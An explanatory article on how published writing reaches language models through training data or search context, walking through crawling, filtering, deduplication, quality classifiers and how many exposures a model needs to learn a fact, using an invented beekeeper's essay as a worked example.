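# How much published writing it takes to change what a future language model learns, and how text reaches training data or context

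## How text can change a language model: training and context

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, which is the text available to the model while it answers. Published writing can affect the weights if a developer includes it in the corpus, the body of text on which the model trains. It can also enter the context when a search tool fetches it during a conversation, without changing the weights.

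Some people already write with language models in mind. The essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that much of the value of writing today comes from getting one's facts, values and preferences into language models. How much a single author can influence a model depends mostly on quantities, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A beekeeper publishes a 1,500-word essay. It describes the Ellerby count, her name for a quick way to estimate the number of mites in a hive, and disputes some standard advice about which way a hive should face.

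### One sentence in a training step

Before a model can process the essay, software splits it into tokens, the units of text the model works on. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives an average of about three quarters of an English word per token, so the essay is about 2,000 tokens long. Unusual words take more tokens. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, shows a tokenizer that uses one token for "trumpet" but four for "flugelhorn". A tokenizer would probably also split a coined name like "Ellerby", and the model would then have to learn the name as a sequence of tokens.

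Say the essay contains the sentence "The Ellerby count takes nine minutes." In training, the model receives the opening, "The Ellerby count takes", and computes a probability for every token that might follow. Perhaps "five" gets 15%, "about" gets 10% and "nine" gets 2% (the figures are made up). The essay itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The error, which the field calls the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

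loss = −ln(0.02) ≈ 3.9

Had the model given "nine" a probability of 50%, the loss would have been about 0.7. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. This slope is the gradient. In the simplest version of the method, each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

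The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. After the step, the model might give "nine" a probability of 2.1% following the same opening. The other tokens in the sentence serve as targets in the same way. Slides from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS, 2026) list the same order: forward pass, comparison, loss, backpropagation, update.

This procedure only adjusts the weights so that the model becomes slightly better at continuing text of that kind. It doesn't store the sentence as a record or mark it as true. If the model can later answer the question "How long does an Ellerby count take?", it is because many such small adjustments added up.

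In a real run, each nudge is also heavily diluted. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released six models in September 2026, along with their data and code. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents how the team built them. The largest has 375 billion parameters (another word for weights), and each update to it used a batch of 33.6 million tokens. The beekeeper's essay would make up about 1/17,000 of one batch, and the pretraining run had 450,000 batches.

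### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a text through these stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a comparison of 41 model releases, found that developers disclosed the amount of data used for 37 releases but its composition by subject for only three.

 

In that comparison, 27 releases had downloadable weights but private data, and five of those described how the developer had acquired its text. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose even less. They don't offer their models for download or release the data and techniques behind them (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model is therefore a better worked example than the models most people use.

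Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. In this stage, the K2-Horizon model was trained only to predict the next token, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining. Some of the text was synthetic, meaning that a machine wrote or rewrote it. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining the whole model family.

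Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Here it used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work. The team also increased the amount of text the model could handle at once, from about 32,000 tokens to about 512,000. Other developers divide the work differently. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 1 trillion from the same corpus after a much stricter quality filter, then 0.9 trillion to lengthen the context. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that received 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 100 billion of long documents. About a third of that midtraining mix consisted of web pages and PDFs, nearly all of them chosen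 for quality or scientific content, so a public essay can still be included at this stage, but the selection is stricter.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. One method, supervised finetuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of its model in five areas, including search, then merged the copies and finished with supervised finetuning on 330 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues did the finetuning first and the reinforcement learning last. In either order, the training material is mostly demonstrations and the model's own attempts, so an ordinary essay has few direct ways to become part of it.

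### Context, retrieval and the knowledge cutoff

A model's weights stop changing once training ends. The LUMS slides describe using the model as a fixed computation that repeats for each new token. Text in the context changes only the input to that computation. If a user pastes in the beekeeper's essay and asks how long the Ellerby count takes, the model can answer correctly from that single copy. In a new conversation without the essay, the answer is no longer available to the model.

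Retrieval automates the pasting. The assistant turns a question into a search query, a search engine returns a list of pages, software places some of their text in the context, and the model writes its answer. Developers now train models directly to search and use the results. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning on search, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (2026) presents a small research agent that the Allen Institute for AI trained entirely in simulated search environments. Such training affects how a model looks for pages and uses them, but it does not place any particular page in its context.

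The beekeeper's difficulty in reaching a model through its context is getting her essay fetched. Space is rarely the constraint, since a context of 512,000 tokens has room for about 250 essays as long as hers. If an assistant fetches five pages of equal length and one is hers, her essay makes up a fifth of the fetched text, a far larger share than any single author could have of a training corpus.

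The routes also differ in timing. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually give a single date, though different parts of the data can end at different times. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, the web pages run to 31 December 2024, a collection of mathematical web pages to September 2024, the arXiv papers to April 2023 and the dedicated copy of Wikipedia to March 2023. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, almost eleven months after the newest of those dates. An essay published in March 2025 was therefore too late for Olmo 3's pretraining, even though the model came out eight months later. An assistant with a search tool could have fetched the essay as soon as a search engine had indexed it.

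### Four aims, four estimates

The beekeeper might want a model to learn a new fact, that the Ellerby count takes nine minutes. No earlier text mentions the method, so training has no established answer to replace, only a general estimate of how long such checks take. She needs to know how many times the fact must appear in the training data, and in how many different wordings, before the model can answer a plain question about it.

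Her argument about hives is a harder case because it contradicts a belief the model already holds ("belief" here means only a claim that the model makes consistently). Beekeeping guides often recommend an entrance that faces south-east, and she thinks the direction makes no difference. Those guides are in the corpus too, so the training run that includes her essay will keep pushing the weights towards their advice. An estimate therefore has to consider the number of her documents, how much text contradicts her claim, and how plausible the model finds the claim to begin with. A model can also get better at predicting her sentences by learning that this particular author rejects the usual advice, and still give the usual advice to everyone who asks.

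Suppose she also wants AI assistants to admit when they are guessing about a sick colony. This is a trait, a tendency that should show up even in situations no document described, so there is no single sentence whose repetitions she could count. The best-documented amounts of text used to change a trait are large. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. Before post-training, the rate of harmful choices in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% in scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. By comparison, the dedicated Wikipedia and Wikibooks text makes up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

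Finally, she may care only about what an assistant tells a user who has search switched on. This doesn't require any change to the model's weights, so the size of the training corpus is irrelevant. The estimate depends on the user's question. If the user asks "What is the Ellerby count?", hers may be the only page on the subject, which is known as a data void, and it could supply the whole answer. But her page may never reach the context if the question is "How do I check a hive for mites?", because many other beekeeping sites cover that too.

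### Documents, tokens, exposures and share

Claims about influence on models use four units, which people often mix up. A document is one item in the training corpus, typically a web page. Tokens measure length. An exposure is one occasion when the model is trained on a statement of a given fact. Share is the fraction of the corpus's tokens that a text makes up.

For the essay the conversion runs as follows:

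- 1,500 words ÷ 0.75 words per token = 2,000 tokens
- 2,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 7.5 billion

One percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 billion tokens, or 75 million essays of 2,000 tokens each. The K2-Horizon model's corpus is roughly that size, but for a closed model the figure is a guess.

The essay's share of a training corpus depends on whether we count documents or tokens. Ettinger and colleagues drew their pretraining data from a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, an average of about 930 tokens per document. At that average, a 15-trillion-token corpus holds about 16 billion documents, so the essay is one in 16 billion documents but accounts for one in every 7.5 billion tokens.

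Exposures need the most care, since they depend on what the developer does with a text as well as on what the author wrote:

exposures = documents kept × statements of the fact in each × times training repeats the document

Developers remove duplicates, so twenty copies of the essay on twenty sites may count as one document. They also upsample some text, repeating it so that it forms a larger share of the corpus. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, pages in the top 5% by quality score are included seven times and pages in the bottom 40% are left out. Two mentions of the nine minutes in the essay would become fourteen exposures if a quality classifier placed the page in the top group, and none if it placed the page in the bottom group.

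The stage of training at which a text appears matters as much as how often it is repeated. The table shows what share of the training data one pass over the essay would make up in four models. It counts everything between general pretraining and post-training as midtraining.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Essay's share of pretraining | Essay's share of midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
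| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 1 in 7.5 billion | 1 in 950 million |
| Solar Open 2 | 10 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 950 million |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | 200 billion | 1 in 2.75 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 500 billion | 50 billion | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 25 million |

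The same essay makes up thirty times as large a share of the small experimental model's pretraining data as of K2-Horizon's, so a percentage from an experiment may not apply to a commercial system. Within Olmo 3, moving the essay from pretraining to midtraining multiplies its share by more than 27. Ettinger and colleagues planned their data with this in mind, judging that a small but valuable source may make no difference among trillions of pretraining tokens and is better saved for midtraining.

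## Getting a text into the training data

Most of the public text in a training corpus comes from web crawls, and developers discard nearly all of what they crawl. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept at most 3.15 billion. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) cut 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. An original English essay should be more likely to be kept than these averages suggest, because the starting counts also include spam, pages in other languages and repeated captures of the same page.

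### Crawling and blocking

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Common Crawl has run one since 2007 and publishes the results as snapshots that anyone can use. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of these snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built the corpus in *The FineWeb Datasets* from 96, and they note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Other developers buy pages. The company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A page that one crawler misses can therefore still reach some models through another.

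Site owners can block crawlers, usually with robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each crawler may fetch. Compliance is voluntary. Ai2's crawler for academic PDFs follows the file, but other crawlers can ignore it. Blocking at the network level is stricter, because the server, or the company that handles its traffic, refuses the connection. Some AI companies use separate crawlers for training and for live search, so a site can block one and allow the other.

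Crawlers' access to websites has narrowed since 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the volunteer Data Provenance Initiative, audited 14,000 web domains. It found that within about a year, robots.txt rules had closed off roughly 5% of all the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the corpus. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers on new domains unless the owner allows them.

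So the beekeeper may be blocking crawlers without having decided to, and her host's settings are the first thing to check. Gwern would even pay to have his site in training corpora, and he thinks authors who withdraw from the open web are being short-sighted.

### From a web page to plain text

The crawler saves a page's HTML, which contains menus, adverts and footers along with the essay. An extraction program then has to pick out the main text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but Li and colleagues got better models by extracting the text themselves. Their small test models scored 24.1 and 24.5 on a combined benchmark when trained on text from two dedicated extraction tools, compared with 20.7 for Common Crawl's version.

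Text extraction loses words inside pictures, as well as text that a script loads after the page opens. Open-source extraction programs also often corrupt or drop formulas and code, so the Beam team wrote its own.

Simple rules then filter pages by language and quality. Penedo and colleagues keep a page if a language classifier gives it at least a 0.65 probability of being in English. In the pipeline for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, the language filter removed about 51% of the documents that reached it, and quality rules then removed 32% of the rest. Ettinger and colleagues' filters for spam, length, repetition and language together removed 84.6% of documents.

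These rules look at the shape of a page and can't tell whether it is true or well argued. FineWeb, for example, drops a page if any of the following holds:

- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters

Together these removed about 22% of the tokens in a test crawl. An essay in ordinary paragraphs passes easily. If the beekeeper also published her mite counts as a long column of dates and numbers, that page would probably fail on both punctuation and line length. Technical pages often fail such tests. The Beam team separated them from the rest early on and gave them their own filters. It then found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the technical text it had kept.

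### Copies and restatements

Software can easily find exact copies by turning each document into a short code, because identical documents get identical codes. Removing these copies eliminated 67% of the documents left in the Olmo 3 pool and reduced Beam's 245 billion pages to 97 billion. Many of the copies were repeated captures of the same page, so these figures are a poor guide to a particular essay's chances of getting into the training data.

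Near-copies need a measure of similarity. Penedo and colleagues break every page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of different sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long, so a method called MinHash computes 112 short fingerprints for each page, designed so that any one fingerprint matches between two pages with probability *s*. The fingerprints form 14 groups of eight. Two pages are duplicates if all eight match in at least one group, which gives:

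P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method catches 99.96% of page pairs with a similarity of 0.9, 77% of those at 0.75, and 5% of those at 0.5. At 0.2, it catches about 1 pair in 28,000.

If a site reposts the essay under a different header, the software will almost certainly match the copy to the original and keep only one of the two. FineWeb's pipeline chooses which one to keep at random. Olmo 3's keeps the most recently crawled version, so a repost without the beekeeper's name could replace her page.

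Independent restatements survive deduplication because MinHash compares wording. "The Ellerby count takes nine minutes" and "You can finish an Ellerby count in nine minutes" state the same fact but share no five-word sequence. Software can also remove documents that are similar in meaning, which could include restatements. Li and colleagues tried this, and their benchmark score fell from 27.5 to 27.1, so they left it out of their pipeline.

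Long quotations are a partial exception. Olmo 3's pipeline also removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words) from within documents, keeping at least one occurrence. A review that quotes half a page of the essay might therefore lose the quotation but keep the reviewer's own sentences. Ten beekeepers explaining the Ellerby count in their own words are more useful for getting it into a corpus than ten reposts.

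Reposts can still make a text appear more often in the training data, depending on how the developer handles duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once and were surprised that it barely helped. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents an earlier model from the institute behind K2-Horizon, describes a pipeline that uses the number of copies as a sign of quality. It keeps one copy and repeats it according to how many it found: three times for a handful of copies, five for up to 100, eight for up to 1,000 and ten beyond that. If the beekeeper's essay were reposted twenty times,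 it would appear five times in that corpus. Ettinger and colleagues also consider the number of copies a weak sign of quality, but they discard the count and use a classifier to decide what to repeat.

### How a quality classifier scores a page

A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles a set of examples its developer considers good. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers for training assistants, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The classifier learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of each half. It then scores every page in the corpus, and the pipeline keeps the top 10%.

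The choice of good examples makes a large difference. Models trained on the selected text scored 41.0 on the combined benchmark, compared with 34.7 to 37.5 when the examples came from Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, or a mixture of those with books. Li and colleagues also tried keeping the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure based on how many other pages link to a page. In a smaller test, this produced worse models than using no quality filter (26.1 against 27.5). Links that help a page in a search engine may therefore not help it get into training data.

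*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples for Li and colleagues' classifier are mostly instructions, questions and answers, with little encyclopedic or book-style prose. A page titled "How long does an Ellerby count take?" that answers in its first line would therefore probably score higher than a reflective essay containing the same fact. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) observes that the random pages used as bad examples also include plenty of well-formed writing. A decent essay can therefore get a low score. Ettinger and colleagues built a similar classifier for Olmo 3 and added chatbot conversations to the good examples, including a million logged exchanges between people and ChatGPT.

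FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, uses a different kind of classifier. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. They kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. They instructed Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that highly technical pages wouldn't dominate. The filtering increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, entertainment and travel.

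An older classifier, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, selected text similar to Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Classifiers differ widely in how they rank pages. The Beam team tested both public ones on a small set of pages whose quality it considered obvious, deliberately including tricky cases such as good writing on taboo subjects. Li and colleagues' classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Beam's own classifier reached 91%, but the company designed both the test and the classifier, so the comparison favors Beam. Stronger evidence for Beam's classifier is that the team also got better models by training on the text it selected. Authors have no single standard of quality to write for, because a page near the top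 of one developer's ranking can fall below the cut in another's.

### Mixture weights and repeats

After filtering, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 levels of quality. To set the share of each topic, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the answers to benchmark questions, and fitted equations to predict the result for any mixture. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted result, while limiting any group of pages to about four to seven repeats.

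The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. So the weight given to a page about bees depends partly on whether pages on similar topics help a tiny model answer benchmark questions, which polishing the page won't change.

At most a third of the 9.67 billion filtered web documents reached the final mix. The share could be lower if the mix counts some documents more than once, as it appears to do for some other sources, whose published counts are larger in the mix than in the pool. The documents in the mix were also longer, averaging about 1,430 tokens compared with 840 in the pool.

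The table shows how much each main step removed in three pipelines. The order of the steps varies, and each percentage is a share of what was left before that step.

| Step | Olmo 3 (documents) | FineWeb (tokens) | Beam, English web (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and rule-based filters | 84.6% | 25% in the final rules; earlier removals not given | 68.3% by rules alone |
| Exact copies | 67% | no separate step | 60% of pages, all languages |
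| Near-copies | 23% | 44% | 53.4% |
| Quality and topic selection | at least 67% | 91% (FineWeb-Edu only) | 55.0% |

A text's subject also greatly affects its chances of getting through Beam's pipeline. About 7% of the general English tokens that entered the last three steps survived, compared with 33% for science and engineering and 35% for mathematics. Beam's training then repeated the English web text 1.5 times on average and the science text 2.1 times, but used only 71% of the web text in other languages. Olmo 3's pretraining web data is English only, so someone publishing in Polish would find it much harder to reach either model.

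### Rewriting by machine

Some web text reaches a model only after another model has rewritten it. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. They used a second model to write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. These two sets and a similar one that others had made from web pages made up about 14% of the midtraining mix. Ettinger and colleagues also had a model rewrite web pages on mathematics, and the rewritten pages made up more than 5% of the mix.

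This sort of rewriting might turn the beekeeper's essay into "How long does an Ellerby count take? Nine minutes." That keeps the fact but could easily drop her name, her evidence and any doubts she expressed. Her argument about hive entrances is more likely to be lost than the nine-minute figure, because a chain of reasoning is hard to fit into a short answer. But one page can yield several questions in different wordings, so her fact might appear in the training data more often than if the original essay had been used.

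Ettinger and colleagues tested machine-made summaries and lists of knowledge extracted from web pages, found that they worked less well than ordinary web text, and left them out of their training data.

### Ways in other than the open web

**Academic PDFs.** A far larger share of academic PDFs than of web pages reached Olmo 3's final mix. Ai2's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs, not counting exact copies. About 84 million such documents, or 35%, are in the final mix, though the share would be lower if the starting figure included exact copies. If the beekeeper wrote up her method as a short paper and put it in a repository, it would have a much better chance of being included than a post on her blog.

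Wikipedia influences pretraining less than its reputation suggests. Olmo 3's final mix contains about two thirds as many tokens from the dedicated copy of Wikipedia and Wikibooks as the pool it was drawn from, so articles in that copy got less than one pass on average. Wikipedia has more influence later, through the questions and answers in midtraining.

**Code repositories.** Olmo 3 was trained on its GitHub code about three times over. Gwern uploads code with plenty of documentation, explanations and examples so that future models will suit the way he works. Putting just an essay on GitHub is less promising, because Ettinger and colleagues' data mixture for Olmo 3 favoured Python over Markdown, the usual format for documentation there.

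**Books and forums.** Developers have long added books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and the forum network Stack Exchange to their web text. Li and colleagues tested such additions on small models and found that they helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but lowered the benchmark score from 31.1 to 29.9 when it was well filtered. Developers may still want these sources for other reasons, such as their long documents or specialist knowledge.

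**Licensed archives.** In 2024 Google signed an agreement with Reddit to train on the site's posts, and OpenAI signed one with News Corp that covers current and archived articles. A letter to a newspaper or an answer on a forum could reach a model through such an agreement even if the site blocks all other crawlers.

**User conversations.** Since 2025 Anthropic has trained on conversations from its consumer products when the user's settings allow it. A reader who pastes the essay into such a chat might add it to the training data, but the author can't arrange or check this.

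Developers reuse each other's datasets. Olmo 3 drew on text that Li and colleagues had already extracted, and on public collections of code and mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a rewritten mathematics dataset, but its licence was too restrictive, so they had another model produce a new version from the same source pages. Publishing data or worked examples under an open licence removes one reason for developers to leave them out or replace them.

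### How long it takes

The newest web pages in Olmo 3's training data date from almost eleven months before its release. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a similar delay, with a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024 and a release on 7 August 2025. These delays are the minimum, for a page crawled just before the cutoff. Assuming a developer refreshes its web data once a year, a page that just misses one cutoff would take almost two years to reach a released model.

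Sources that developers copy from older datasets can be more out of date. Olmo 3's dedicated copy of Wikipedia was 32 months old when the model was released, so a correction to a Wikipedia article could take longer to reach the model than a new blog post would.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are among the most widely used, don't publish which pages they train on, the rules and classifiers that select them, how much weight each source gets or how often text is repeated. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often guard such choices as trade secrets. Even Reflection, whose report on Beam is unusually detailed about how much text each step removed, keeps its extraction program private. An author can search some open corpora for a page, but can only guess at the chance that a closed model was trained on it.

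### The odds for one essay

The beekeeper can still make a rough estimate by multiplying the chances that the essay survives each step. **Every rate in this table is assumed.** The middle column is for an original English essay on a small public site, and the outer columns show a plausible range for the answer.

| Step | Low (assumed) | Middle (assumed) | High (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crawler whose data the developer uses captures the page before the cutoff | 30% | 60% | 90% |
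| Extraction keeps the main text | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| The page passes the language and rule-based filters | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| A copy of the text survives the removal of duplicates | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Quality and topic selection keeps the page | 10% | 33% | 60% |
| **Chance of reaching the training mix** | **1.5%** | **14%** | **50%** |

The quality selection rates have some basis in real pipelines. Li and colleagues kept 10%, Olmo 3's final mix kept at most a third, and a rule that discards only the bottom 40% of pages would keep 60%. The crawling rates have no such basis, and they are also the ones the beekeeper can influence most. If opening her site to crawlers raised the crawling rate from 60% to 90%, the middle estimate would rise from 14% to 21%.

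To get from there to exposures, assume that the developer repeats the page 1.5 times on average, close to Beam's figure for English web text, and that the essay mentions the nine minutes twice:

0.14 × 1.5 × 2 ≈ 0.4 expected exposures

In the middle case, the essay has an 86% chance of contributing nothing to pretraining and a 14% chance of contributing about three exposures, so the average matches neither outcome.

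Restatements make it much more likely that a finding reaches the training data. Suppose five other beekeepers describe the Ellerby count on their own sites, in their own words, and each page has the same 14% chance of getting in. The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. This assumes the five outcomes are independent, but the same classifier would score all five pages and the same topic weight would apply to them, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

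## How many exposures teach a model a new fact

If the beekeeper's essay passes a developer's filters, it gives the model about three exposures to the nine-minute figure, which is probably far too few. In controlled experiments, small models usually need roughly a hundred to a thousand exposures to a fact before they answer questions about it reliably, even when it contradicts nothing they have learned. Larger models can learn rarer facts, but they also train on much larger corpora, so the number of exposures needed may fall only modestly. That number also depends on how far apart the exposures are, how varied their wording is and when they come in training.

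### Facts measured in bits

Counting exposures in a real corpus is nearly impossible, because a fact can appear anywhere in trillions of tokens. Researchers therefore invent facts and control how often they appear in the training data. For Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work. A program drew the other values at random, so a model couldn't guess one from another. The program then put each value into one of about 50 sentence templates and shuffled the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on only these biographies.

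"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" measured learning in bits. Each person's birth city was one of 200, so it carries log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits. A model has stored none of those bits if it gives the right city a probability of 1 in 200, and all of them if it is certain of the right city. A whole biography contains 47.6 bits, and in a set of 100,000 people each name adds about 10.6 more. Dividing the total bits a model has stored by its number of parameters gives the bits stored per parameter.

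The fullest models held about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 after 100. The biographies of 100,000 people contain about 5.8 million bits, so a model of roughly 3 million parameters could hold them after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 it would need to be twice that size. It therefore takes 1,000 exposures to fill a model to capacity, and a model with room to spare can learn from fewer. Capacity is not a problem for the beekeeper, because her figure of nine minutes contains at most about six bits, if any whole number up to 60 was equally likely, and a model of 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits.

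Those models had no other text to learn, which made the task easier. In a second experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the training tokens from a pool of junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model had learned a twentieth as much from them as it did without the junk. Even with more exposures, it didn't match that junk-free result, reaching a third of it after 300 and nearly all of it after 1,000. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm. The harm came from the many details that each appeared too rarely to learn, and the web has plenty of these, such as product serial numbers.

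Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography cut the loss of storage capacity from twentyfold to twofold. The models learned, without being told, that text with this label was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name at the top of each page could have the same effect. If so, models would learn a fact more readily when it appeared on a site full of other learnable facts, provided the developer kept the site's name in the training text.

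### Gain and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through a more realistic training run:

1. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars.
2. They took saved copies of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from three points in its pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The models had 1 billion or 7 billion parameters.
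3. They resumed the training on its original data and inserted the passages. The model met some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or reworded.
4. After every step they measured the probability that the model gave to the right ending of various test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements.

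The probability rose sharply within a few dozen steps of each insertion, then fell as the model trained on other text. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for reworded sentences, and least for sentences that combined statements. On this account, a model learns a fact when enough remains of many small gains for it to produce the right answer.

The forgetting followed a regular curve. If *t* is the number of steps since the last exposure, then roughly:

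share of the gain that is left = 1 − *a* × log₁₀(*t*)

The 7-billion-parameter model had an *a* of 0.23 at the middle checkpoint when both the passages and the test sentences were reworded. So 54% of the gain is left after 100 steps, 31% after 1,000, 8% after 10,000 and none after about 22,000, or roughly 90 billion tokens in this run. The learnability threshold, as Chang and colleagues call it, is the longest gap between exposures that still lets the gains build up. If the gaps are longer, each exposure starts again from zero, however long training continues.

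The beekeeper's sentence can serve as an example. Suppose the model starts by giving "nine" a probability of 2%, and each exposure adds 1 to the natural logarithm of that probability, which multiplies it by about 2.7. (The size of the gain is made up. The forgetting uses the measured 0.23.) Suppose also that the model loses the same share of its accumulated gain in every gap:

gain after an exposure = gain left from earlier exposures + 1

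| Steps between exposures | Gain left at the next exposure | Gain after 1, 2 and 3 exposures | Gain after many | Highest probability of "nine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 1.00, 1.54, 1.83 | 2.17 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 1.00, 1.31, 1.41 | 1.45 | 8.5% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.4% |

With gaps of 25,000 steps, each exposure raises the probability to 5.4%, but it falls back to 2% before the next one. With gaps of 100 steps, it climbs to 18%. In this example, adding more repeats at the same spacing soon stops helping, while spacing them more closely helps. Learning is probably easier in real training. Chang and colleagues expect that if a fact recurs often enough, its probability will keep rising until the model can state it.

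The threshold is an extrapolation. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting over about 1,500 steps and extended the line to more than ten times that length. For reworded material in the larger model, they estimate a threshold of 87 billion to 295 billion tokens between exposures, depending on the checkpoint. Over K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, that would mean between 50 and 170 evenly spaced exposures just to bring a fact to the point where gains start to add up.

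The threshold also depends on batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the corresponding threshold at the middle checkpoint fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. K2-Horizon's batches are eight times as large as OLMo's, so its threshold could be higher and the minimum number of exposures lower.

### Invented facts in ordinary text

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the beekeeper's situation. The researchers invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 texts of about 20 tokens in the style of blog posts, forum replies, news items and adverts. The researchers mixed these texts into the web data they used to pretrain 360-million-parameter models, then tested the models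 with multiple-choice questions.

In English, accuracy rose from about 34% with no exposures to 96%. Most of the rise came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off near 1,000. These results agree well with Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, even though the text was far more natural. However, the test was fairly easy, because a model that only loosely connects Arqous with celery can pick the right answer out of four but might not come up with it unprompted.

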